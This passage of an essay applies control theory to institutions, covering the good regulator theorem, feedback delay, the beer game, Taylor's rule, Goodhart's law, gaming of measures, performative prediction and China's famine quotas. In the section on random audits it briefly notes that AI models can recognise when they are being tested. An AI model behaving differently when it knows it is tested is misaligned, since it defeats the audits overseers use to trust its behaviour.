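The bound concerns uncertainty, which can be low even when a regulator fails. A benefits office that refuses every applicant, for example, makes perfectly predictable decisions, with zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can count some errors as worse than others.

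### Whether a good regulator needs a model

A regulator that needs information about a system may also seem to need a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded in the abstract that good regulation requires making a model, and that a successful and efficient brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

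They proved something narrower, which applies only to the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest are those without needless variation in their responses. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the result, such a regulator's responses are a deterministic function of the system's states. Suppose that two antibiotics cure an infection equally well. A doctor who tosses a coin between them is as successful as one who always prescribes the same drug, but only the second doctor is as simple as possible. Her prescriptions form a table that lists a drug for each illness, and this table is the "model" in the theorem. It may list the same drug for two illnesses, and it needn't include anything about how either illness works.

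The theorem shows less than the paper's title may suggest. A good regulator need only behave as if it had worked out the system's state and then chosen a response. It need not reconstruct the system internally, as people do when they build a model of the economy. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the claim "simply false" if "model" means that kind of reconstruction. The theorem also does not cover every good regulator, since it leaves out the doctor with the coin. Nor does it show that a regulator with a model will regulate well, since an agency may forecast floods accurately but have no trucks to respond with.

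The loose reading is still common. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rightly rejects using the theorem to argue for machine consciousness, but accepts that a thermostat "contains a model of room temperature".

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in the 1970s, requires more than a table. Under its assumptions, a controller that keeps cancelling a whole class of disturbances must contain something that reproduces the process generating them. For a steady loss of heat, a running total of past errors is enough, because the total stays constant once the error is zero. To cancel a yearly cycle completely, the controller needs a component that can sustain a yearly cycle, such as a calendar of planned changes.

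Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a general version of the result:

1. The environment produces disturbances and runs by itself, without any influence from the controller or the thing it controls.
2. The whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there, wherever it starts.
3. Once there, the controller runs without depending on further readings.
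4. Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Using the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues show that the controller models the combined system of the environment, the controller and the thing it controls, where a "model" is a simplified version whose steps match those of the original. To show that it models the environment alone, they need the fourth assumption, which they find hard to justify in practice. The third assumption is also strong. A controller that keeps a temperature within a range despite random noise violates it, because the controller has to keep reacting to its readings.

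*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) rescues the claim that every good regulator has a model by changing what "model" means. An observer chooses which combined states of the regulator and its environment count as good. The regulator succeeds if some of these good states form a set that the pair never leaves once inside it. The observer can then interpret each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. The paper proves that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new readings, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

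The repaired theorem covers all good regulators, but only by allowing trivial models. We can interpret a doorstop that holds a door open as having a single belief that never changes. Interpreting a detective as having beliefs that narrow as the clues come in is more informative, because it helps explain how the detective does the work. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model.

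Wentworth looked instead for conditions that force a regulator to build a real model. He opens the post with his answer, an information bottleneck. Suppose an investigator must write a short file before anyone knows which decision it will inform. A recommendation for one decision won't be enough, so the file has to preserve what the evidence implies about the situation itself. This condition is common in institutions that keep records for their successors, so Wentworth's version is probably more useful for them than the original slogan.

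### When nobody can list the states

These theorems start with a set of states and a set of responses, but a fire brigade has no such list. If its chief distinguishes ten kinds of fire and five responses, Ashby's minimum is two outcomes. If she distinguishes a thousand kinds of fire instead, the minimum rises to two hundred, although the fires and the brigade are the same. Ashby accepted that people can often draw the boundary between a system and its disturbances in several reasonable ways. For an institution, a figure in bits therefore mostly reflects the choice of categories. Comparing two arrangements using the same categories is safer, such as a brigade before and after it loses its only boat.

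Institutions can also add responses to the table. During a flood, a council may borrow fishing boats that appear in none of its plans. New disturbances also appear, some because people react to the regulator. Many disturbances never need an official response, because neighbours share food or a shop finds another supplier. An office with fewer responses than the public has problems may therefore do quite well. A critic who predicts its failure from Ashby's law has to show that the office can't find new responses and that people won't handle the problems themselves.

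The internal model principle is even harder to apply to institutions. It assumes that the controller doesn't influence the environment that disturbs it, but a central bank does influence the economy it responds to. Neither theorem about models implies that an institution needs an explicit one. The bakeries in the earlier example came closer to baking what the town would buy, even though no baker had a model of the town's tastes.

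Two modest claims carry over even without a complete list. If two cases need different treatment and an office treats them alike, it will get at least one wrong. And if the difference between them never reaches whoever decides, the decision can reflect it only by luck. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Cosma Shalizi calls requisite variety a very simple theorem with truly profound consequences. For institutions, its use is mostly practical. An investigator can take two applicants who need different things, such as one who can travel to an interview and one who can't, and follow both files to find where the office stops distinguishing them.

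## What delay and overcorrection do

A regulator with enough possible responses and good information can still make an error larger if its correction arrives late. Suppose a health service suddenly loses 1,000 nurses. Each month it responds reasonably to its staffing figures, hiring 30% of any shortage they show or letting go 30% of any surplus, but the figures are six months old. For the first six months they show no shortage, so the service hires no one. Then it hires 300 nurses a month, and a little over nine months after the loss it has enough. The figures still show a shortage, so it keeps hiring until month 15, when it has 1,300 nurses too many. It then cuts staff for too long for the same reason, and by month 27 it is about 1,570 nurses short.

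### The arithmetic of delay

Write x for the shortage, k for the gain (here, the share of the shortage that the service corrects each month) and T for the delay. Then

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

The left side is how fast the shortage is changing now. The right side is the response to the shortage of T months ago. Jadlovská (2014), in *Application of Lambert W Function in Oscillation Theory*, derives what happens for every value of the product kT:

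- up to 1/e, or about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly to zero
- between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, it swings past the goal and back, but each swing is smaller than the last
- above π/2, each swing is larger than the last

With no delay, kT is zero and any gain works. With a delay of six months, the same health service does very differently at three different gains:

| Gain per month | kT | First swing past the goal | Next swing back |
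|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.36 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 700 too many, month 17 | 460 short, month 30 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1,300 too many, month 15 | 1,570 short, month 27 |

The most cautious service takes about 28 months to bring the shortage below 100 nurses. At a gain of 0.2, the service first reaches the right number of nurses in month 11, but it still has about 130 too many in its sixth year.

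At the limit, where kT is π/2, the swings stay the same size and each cycle lasts four delays, which is two years here. The service then hires fastest when it has exactly enough nurses, because that is when the worst of the shortage appears in its figures. A regular cycle about four times as long as an institution's reporting and decision time is therefore a reason to suspect that the institution is causing the cycle.

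The swings in a real health service could not keep growing, because it would run out of nurses to hire. Lecture notes from Florida State University illustrate the effect of a natural limit with an equation for delayed growth towards a ceiling. If time is measured in units of the delay, raising the strength of the response from 1 to 2 turns swings that fade into a lasting cycle of constant size.

### The beer game

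People produce such cycles even when the disturbance is a single small step. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more from the next player up the chain, and the beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1.00. The players are not allowed to talk, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week five.

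Sterman used the 11 games, out of 48, whose handwritten records were accurate enough. The 44 players were MIT students and business executives. On average, the teams' costs were ten times those of a simulated team that followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and had no more information than the players. The optimum was too complex to calculate, but it could not have cost more than the simulated team's result. Stocks ran out, then piled up far beyond their starting level, in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Customers never ordered more than eight cases a week, but the factory's orders peaked at 32 on average. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's.

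To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

Here a is the gain, and b is the share of outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The average b was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders. Sterman compares the players to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. Beer on order is easy to neglect, since it costs nothing yet and is less noticeable than an empty shelf. Players also seem to have underestimated how long deliveries take.

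Two factories show how much b matters. In one, the player ordered about two-thirds of the gap every week and ignored what was already on the way. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, although its distributor never asked for more than 20. In the other, the player corrected about a third of the gap each week and counted everything on order. That factory's orders swung less than its distributor's, which climbed to 50. The lowest-cost settings in the simulation corrected the whole gap every week, with b equal to one, so a high gain does no harm in this game if the player counts the orders already placed.

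Few players blamed themselves. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a surge to between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a collapse. Many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped, but he points out that a player who ignores outstanding orders will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders from the customer back to the factory. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand varied and removed the usual operational causes. The effect remained, so it can't be explained only as a sensible reaction to unknown demand.

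Data from the real economy fit the same pattern. In American data for 1947 to 1987, Sterman found that the further an industry was from the consumer, the more its output fluctuated and the later the fluctuations came, with the largest swings in primary materials. These are totals for whole industries, and other things could enlarge the swings, such as shocks that hit mines and steelworks directly. Sterman also finds it implausible that real managers forget their own orders. He suspects that firms instead fail to account for what their competitors have under way. A developer who starts an office block during a shortage often doesn't know how many competitors have done the same, so nobody counts all the offices under construction.

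### A control law for interest rates

Institutions rarely write down their gain. Monetary policy comes closest, thanks to a formula that the economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the short-term interest rate that the Fed steers, p is inflation over the past year, and y is how far output is above its trend, all in per cent. If inflation is at its 2% target and output is on trend, the rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 5% and output stays on trend, the rate should be 8.5%, an increase of 4.5 points for a 3-point rise in inflation.

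The central bank has to raise its interest rate by more than inflation rises because borrowers respond to the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. If inflation rises by three points and the bank raises its rate by only two, borrowing becomes a point cheaper in real terms. People then borrow and spend more, which pushes inflation up further, so the loop has positive feedback even though the bank raised its rate.

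According to Taylor (1999), in *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules*, this happened in the United States. He estimates that the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 percentage points for each percentage point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, when inflation climbed, and by 1.53 between 1987 and 1997, when it was low and steady. This agrees with Milton Friedman's view that the thermostat began to work in the mid-1980s. Taylor acknowledges that oil prices and government budgets also differed between the two periods. He argues that calmer conditions did not cause the stronger response, because the Fed's records show that it gradually learned how to set policy.

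The Fed never adopted the formula as binding, and Taylor did not want it to. Someone has to judge whether a rise in prices is temporary, and he thought the Fed was right to depart from the formula when it lent support after the 1987 stock-market crash. A looser rule still has an advantage over deciding from scratch each time, because people can anticipate what the central bank will do.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

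In March 2021 the Fed's policymakers expected inflation of 2.4% for the year. Inflation kept rising and peaked at 7% in June 2022, according to *How Much Has the Fed's New Policy Framework Contributed to Inflation*. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, although Tatar and Wieland find that Taylor-type rules had clearly signalled a rise in 2021. AIER, a free-market institute, points out that inflation rose faster than the Fed's rate from late 2021 to mid-2022, so the real rate fell. In June 2022 the Fed's rate was still at most 1.75%, while Taylor's formula gives 11.5% for inflation of 7%, even with output on trend.

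The Fed responded late for several reasons. In 2020 it had adopted a strategy that put more weight on employment and less on raising rates before inflation appeared. Romer and Romer (2024) investigated that strategy, and *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* (2025), by Employ America, an advocacy group that supports the strategy, reports that Romer and Romer blamed it for the slow response. The bad forecast would have delayed the Fed under most strategies.

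How much harm the delay did is less clear. *What If?* (Barnichon, 2022) estimates that changes in the Fed's rate take at least a year to affect inflation much. It also estimates that if the Fed had foreseen everything in March 2021 and chosen the path that best balanced inflation against unemployment, inflation in June 2022 would have been about one percentage point lower (likely range 0.2 to 2) and unemployment about two points higher (1 to 3). Keeping inflation low throughout would have meant unemployment above 10%. Fortune (2023) reported a Bloomberg Economics simulation in which the Fed started nine months earlier and inflation in early 2023 was 5.9%, compared with the actual 5.8%.

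Both results come from models, and Barnichon's uses data from the calmer years of 1990 to 2007. They may also leave out some of the harm from waiting, because a central bank influences borrowing partly through what people expect it to do. *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy* finds that forecasters came to expect a stronger response to inflation only after the first rate rise. Still, a loop that needs a year to act can do little about a surge that peaks after fifteen months. Starting late forced the Fed to raise rates in bigger steps, which Money and Banking's *The Costs of Acting Too Little Too Late* called awkward but necessary in June 2022. In the delay equation, this means the Fed raised its gain without shortening its delay, which risks overshooting.

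### Remedies and what they cost

Faster sensing reduces T, which makes a higher gain safe. If the health service's figures were two months old, a gain of 0.3 would give a kT of 0.6, and the largest surplus would be about 120 nurses instead of 1,300. But early figures are usually less reliable. Taylor notes that a quarter is probably too short to average out temporary jumps in commodity prices, but it is too long to leave the interest rate unchanged. Averaging over more quarters would remove the jumps but make the data older.

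Smaller steps reduce k. They are also easy to reverse if the reading was wrong, and Equitable Growth's *The Fed is aggressively but perhaps deliberately playing catch-up on inflation* defends the Fed's slow start on these grounds, since the signs of inflation were ambiguous in 2021 and clear in 2022. But smaller steps leave the error uncorrected for longer. The most cautious health service would take more than two years to get close to full staffing.

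A forecast lets a regulator respond to the conditions that will exist when its correction takes effect. The effects of its own past decisions are the easiest to forecast. If the health service subtracted the nurses it had hired since the date of its figures, it would hire 1,000 and stop. Forecasting the disturbance is harder, as the Fed's 2.4% shows, and a regulator that trusts a wrong forecast acts on an error that doesn't exist.

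Buffers reduce the harm a delay causes without shortening it. A pool of temporary staff could cover the wards for six months, and a brewery can hold spare stock. Someone has to pay for the buffer while it sits unused. A buffer can also hide a problem, because customers notice nothing until the stock runs out.

The last remedy is to decide on the response beforehand, so that nobody has to meet before it takes effect. Taylor gives the example of automatic stabilisers. When unemployment rises, benefit payments go up and tax revenue grows more slowly without any new vote. Legislators set tax rates and benefits mostly for other reasons, so the strength of these stabilisers is partly accidental. The simplest such response is an automatic stop. A fuse cuts the current when it gets too high, and a stock exchange can halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

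Whoever sets the threshold for a stop has to choose it without knowing the circumstances in which it will be reached. If the threshold is too low, the stop interrupts harmless activity and people will want to raise the threshold or switch the stop off, while if it is too high, the damage happens before the stop takes effect. Giving an official the power to override the stop helps in cases that nobody foresaw, such as the crash of 1987, but brings back some of the delay. After a stop, someone still has to find and repair the fault and decide when to restart.

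### When the error grows by itself

The nurse shortage stayed at 1,000 until someone acted, but many errors grow in the meantime. If the error grows at a rate r, the equation becomes

x′(t) = r x(t) − k x(t − T)

The gain now has to be larger than r, or the correction never catches up, but not so large that the swings widen. With a six-month delay and growth of 5% a month, any gain between 0.05 and about 0.23 works. At 15% a month, the gain has to lie between 0.15 and about 0.175. The stability conditions that Jadlovská derives imply that this range disappears once rT reaches one, and then no gain can steady the process. The delay therefore has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

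This limit applies to an overseer that responds only in proportion to old readings. An overseer that also tracks its own past corrections can exceed the limit, but a new disturbance still grows throughout the delay. If errors double every three months and a correction takes six months, each new error quadruples before the correction takes effect, as does each mistake in the forecast. The overseer needs enough strength and accuracy to handle this growth, and each further doubling within the delay doubles the strength and accuracy it needs.

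A slow overseer therefore can't steady a much faster process by reacting to it. It has to limit the process beforehand, by slowing its growth, capping its size or making it stop automatically. For example, a fire crew two hours away can't contain a fire that doubles in size every hour unless someone cut a firebreak before it started. The same problem arises when a company can build an AI model in less time than it takes to check one.

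## What happens when people respond to being measured

Unlike the air measured by a thermostat, people often know what an institution measures about them and what it does with the result. If a job centre starts paying its staff for each person they place in work, the staff can help the easiest cases first and leave the others waiting. The number of placements then goes up while the people who most need help get less of it.

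In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) borrow the philosopher Ian Hacking's word "interactive" for classifications that people respond to. People who know how an institution has classified them may grow into the category, dispute it or try to get out of it. The institution may then redraw its categories, and people respond again.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

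In the early 1970s, many central banks began to target the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. According to *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account, this led the British economist Charles Goodhart to remark that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited evidence. Some of the breakdown would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually steady record is usually due partly to luck, and the oil shock of 1973–74 disturbed all the relationships at once.

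The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a stronger claim because it allows no exceptions. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, trace it to a 1997 article by Strathern, who was writing about examinations.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more likely the number is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Both corruption and distortion happened in some American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers improved the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They also offered burglars lighter punishment for confessing to other unsolved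 burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, is that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, and that statistical relationships in past data partly reflect those decisions. A change of policy can therefore change the relationships, so economists can't rely on them to forecast the new policy's effects.

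In one of his examples, sellers can't tell whether a higher price means more demand for their own goods or a rise in all prices. They produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. With 0.5 as an illustrative figure,

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has varied around 2% for years and sellers expect 2%, each extra point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output. A government that took this for a permanent trade-off might raise inflation to 6% and expect 2% more output, but the gain would last only until sellers came to expect 6%. If inflation also becomes more erratic, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less, so each extra point may add less than half a per cent to output.

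Goodhart's law predicts that a relationship will break but doesn't explain why. Campbell's law attributes the break to pressure to corrupt the number, and adds that the work being measured also suffers. Nobody in Lucas's example corrupts anything, since the sellers are only trying to forecast prices. His critique also allows for good short-term forecasts while a policy stays the same.

A measure can fail even when nobody responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure, and only one requires people with goals of their own. A gauge may read too low in a gale because its makers didn't design it for such strong winds. A company that builds many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind. Anyone who picks the highest scores on a noisy measure will also pick some that were high by luck.

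### How gaming affects selection

Gaming means raising a score without raising the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose that a candidate's score S is the sum of true value V and gaming G, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. True value has a standard deviation of 1, and gaming has a standard deviation of s. Then the expected true value of a candidate with score S is

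E(V | S) = S ÷ (1 + s²)

When s is 0.5, a candidate who scores 2 has an expected true value of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. When s rises to 2, the expected true value for the same score falls to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The share of candidates who score above 2 also rises from about 4% to 19%, so anyone who looks only at the scores will think the candidates have improved.

A university with a fixed number of places loses less than these figures suggest, because it can raise its cut-off. If it admits the top tenth of candidates, gaming lowers their average true value from about 1.6 to 0.8, compared with zero under a lottery. The drop depends on how much gaming differs between candidates. If everyone gained the same ten points from a tutor, the university would admit the same people as before, and the only loss would be the time and money spent on tutors.

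*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that selecting on a noisy measure seems the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes's rule shows how far to discount a high score. In this example, the university can correct its expectations by dividing every score by five, but that doesn't change the ranking or recover the information that gaming has hidden.

The normal distribution also makes extreme gaming very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of selecting very hard on a measure depends on how often extreme gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are common enough, selecting for ever higher scores can do harm, not just stop helping. For example, suppose that 99 candidates in 100 get a score equal to their true value, and the other gets ten extra points by buying the answers. A score of 3 then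 almost certainly belongs to an excellent candidate, and a score of 10 to a cheat of about average ability.

### When rewards pull effort away from other work

People can game a measure without being dishonest. A teacher who gets a bonus for test results may spend more time on the tested material. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well.

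In a simplified version, a teacher spends m hours a week on tested material and u hours on everything else. She values each hour of either at a for its own sake, and the bonus adds b for each hour on tested material. Her effort costs her

½m² + ½u² + cmu

where c, between 0 and 1, is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. Her best choice is

m = a/(1 + c) + b/(1 − c²)

u = a/(1 + c) − cb/(1 − c²)

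If a is 15 and c is 0.5, the teacher spends ten hours on tested material and ten on everything else when there is no bonus. A bonus of 3 changes this to fourteen hours and eight. She works two more hours in total, but her pupils get two fewer hours of untested material, and a bigger bonus would reduce that time further. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, the school gains only if an hour of tested material is worth more than half an hour of the rest.

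Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. The model also gives a reason to assign measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one task doesn't take time away from the other. Sales staff who must also give honest advice, and scientists whose careers depend on how many papers they publish, face the same choice as the teacher.

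A randomised trial in Kenya produced much the same pattern. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on 100 primary schools, 50 of which were picked at random for a prize scheme. Teachers there could win between 21% and 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well in the district exams. By the second year, their pupils scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on those exams than pupils in the other schools. They did no better on exams that didn't count towards the prizes. Their teachers missed as many days as before and set no more homework, but held more exam-preparation sessions.

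Because the schools that took part were chosen at random, differences between schools are unlikely to explain the result. The trial showed that the gain didn't carry over to the other exams, but not whether pupils lost anything through the extra preparation.

### Models that change their own data

A prediction can change what it predicts even if nobody is trying to beat it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on recent loans, it uses data that the model helped to create.

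Suppose that 10% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. Then, in per cent,

next prediction = 10 + 0.5 × current prediction

A bank that starts by predicting that 10% of borrowers will default sees 15% default. It then predicts 15% and sees 17.5%, and its predictions eventually settle at 20%. They are now accurate, but half of the defaults happen because of the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

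Their general condition for reaching a stable model uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. Its strong convexity γ is how sharply, at the least, it curves upwards, and its smoothness β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

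ε < γ/β

The data must respond to the model less strongly than the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness. The proof shows that each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below one. If the bank uses squared error as its loss, γ equals β, so one point of predicted risk must add less than one point of real risk. If it added 1.2 points, the predictions would keep rising until everyone defaulted.

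When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model alternates forever between two predictions, as a traffic app might. If the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and the road stays clear. After retraining on that day's data, the app predicts a clear road, so drivers take it and cause a jam.

Most neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without it under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even under the original conditions, retraining only approaches the stable model, so in practice people stop retraining once the updates are small. Similar feedback loops arise in predictive policing, recommendations and models that train on generated text. *Retraining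 Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize such loops.

A bank that checks only whether its predictions come true will find nothing wrong with the stable model. To find out how many defaults its rates cause, the bank could charge a few randomly chosen applicants the lowest rate and see how many default.

### Remedies for gaming

Using several measures helps if people have to game each one in a different way. In the selection example, a candidate with a single score of 2 has an expected true value of 0.4. If the 2 is instead the average of four scores, each with independent gaming of standard deviation 2, the expected true value is 1. But if the same coaching raises all four scores, averaging doesn't help. More measures also leave fewer tasks unmeasured, but reporting takes more time.

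Random audits allow an institution to check a few cases much more carefully than it could check them all. Suppose a false claim is worth £100, and an audit always detects it and cancels the payment. If auditors check one claim in twenty, cheating loses money on average when the fine is more than £1,900.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago's schools by finding classes where scores jumped and then fell back, and where many pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003), they report that the school system retested over 100 classrooms in 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes their method had flagged. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, and so did classes chosen at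 random. An audit like this only works if nobody can change their behaviour for it, which is also a problem when AI models recognise that they are being tested.

It matters who does the auditing. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may overlook manipulation (*Goodhart's law*).

Another option is to reveal the measure late. An exam board can publish a syllabus of a hundred topics and draw ten of them on the morning of the exam, so pupils have to learn most of the syllabus to prepare. If the board hid the syllabus too, pupils wouldn't know what to study. Lucas gives a related argument for openness, that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they understand its rules.

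Secrecy also protects measures that are easy to fake. Farrell and Fourcade mention lenders who use the average battery level of an applicant's phone to predict repayment. The measure would probably stop working if applicants knew about it, because keeping a phone charged is easier than becoming creditworthy. But people who don't know how a lender has classified them can't correct a mistake or object to the rule.

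Human judgement can consider things that no score covers. A head teacher who sits in on lessons may notice that a class does nothing but practice papers. But she can only visit a few lessons, she may favour teachers she likes, and teachers can teach differently when she is watching. Her judgement is most useful where the unmeasured work matters a lot and she has no stake in the score.

### When a measure stays useful

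A measure can stay useful despite a lot of gaming if the easiest way to score well is to do what it is supposed to reward. The quickest way to pass a supervised typing test, for example, is to learn to type. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants, the data change more in response to the model when applicants can alter their records easily. A lender therefore does better to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of repayments.

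Even a heavily gamed score can be better than no score, as the comparison with a lottery showed. But it can become useless if weaker candidates game it much more than stronger ones do. In the example where gaming has a standard deviation of 2, this happens when the correlation between gaming and true value reaches −0.5. If the correlation is more negative than that, candidates with higher scores are worse on average, and the university would do better to draw lots. If gaming has a standard deviation of 0.5, no correlation can make the score useless.

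The university can't calculate that correlation from the scores alone, so it needs evidence of true value that nobody had a reason to game. A school authority, for example, could each year give a random sample of pupils a second test that doesn't affect anyone's pay or career. If scores on the official test rise for five years while scores on the second test stay flat, the official scores are no longer good evidence that pupils are learning more.

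## Bureaucracies: reports, rules and appeals

A tax office gets most of its measurements from the people it taxes. The law requires them to fill in a return, a clerk applies a rule to the figures, a superior decides the cases that the rule doesn't settle, and the office sends a bill or a refund. These steps are the sensing, selection and correction of a bureaucracy. Other loops correct the office itself, through auditors, appeal tribunals, courts and, more slowly, elections.

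Selecting by rule lets thousands of clerks treat similar cases alike, and it gives applicants a rule to cite when a clerk gets a case wrong. Selecting by rank deals with the exceptions, but each superior has less time for a case than the clerk below and usually knows it only from a summary. A bureaucracy can therefore handle many ordinary cases quickly, but only a few unusual ones.

### What a form leaves out

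Before an office can apply a rule to people, it has to sort them into categories. The political scientist James Scott calls this making them "legible". As Farrell and Fourcade summarise his account, officials gave up a detailed but ambiguous picture of social life for a thin one they could act on. They also changed society to fit the picture, imposing surnames so that they could tax individuals and rebuilding the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control.

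The lost detail matters only if it should have affected the decision, which can happen when officials use a category for a purpose it wasn't made for. Annual income is the right figure for an annual income tax, but a poor guide to whether someone had any money in March.

People usually know what a form about them leaves out. But Farrell and Fourcade argue that democratic governments often ignored their objections when they were inconvenient, especially those from marginalised groups, while authoritarian governments left little room for anything beyond passive resistance.

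### Grain quotas and famine in China

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that rural areas as a whole still had enough food after the government took its share. In 1959 they kept about 2,329 calories per person per day, compared with the roughly 804 needed to avoid mass death and 1,871 needed for heavy labour and healthy child development. The countryside as a whole would have had too little only if the government had taken 73% of that year's harvest, several times the recorded share. The food must therefore have been very unequally distributed.

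The central government set each region's grain quota at the start of the year. It aimed to take all the grain that people didn't need for food and seed, and it estimated the coming harvest from past ones. Because checking a harvest often took more than a year, the estimate usually rested on figures at least two years old. Collectors took the quota in the autumn even if the harvest had failed. The state had banned private grain storage and stopped peasants from moving, so they had to live on what was left.

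Meng and colleagues show the effect with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets fixed quotas that give everyone the same amount on average.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 taken | 29 taken | 134 received |
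| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the region with the better land starves. If the government had divided the actual harvest equally, everyone would have had 112 tons. Powers's test would identify the city's food supply as the controlled variable, since it stays the same while the farmers absorb the whole loss. In real cities, the government did cut rations, but it usually kept them above subsistence.

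The historical data fit the example. Death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person, but only during the famine. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues also estimated harvests from weather, land and population. As a further check, they counted survivors by year of birth in the 1990 census. Counties with good natural conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born just before or during the famine.

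"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" attributes 32% to 43% of the famine deaths to the quota system. This rough estimate compares the actual deaths with those expected if quotas had matched each harvest. That would have required much faster reports as well as adjustable quotas, so the figure includes the effects of both outdated information and rigid quotas.

The government blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests. Inflated reports would have raised later quotas and made the shortage worse, and Meng and colleagues treat this explanation and the rigidity of the quotas as complementary. But local leaders also under-reported harvests, often to keep grain for their own people or for themselves. A quota that doesn't depend on this year's report removes much of the reason to lie in it. The rigid quotas that did so much harm may therefore have been partly a defence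 against false reporting.

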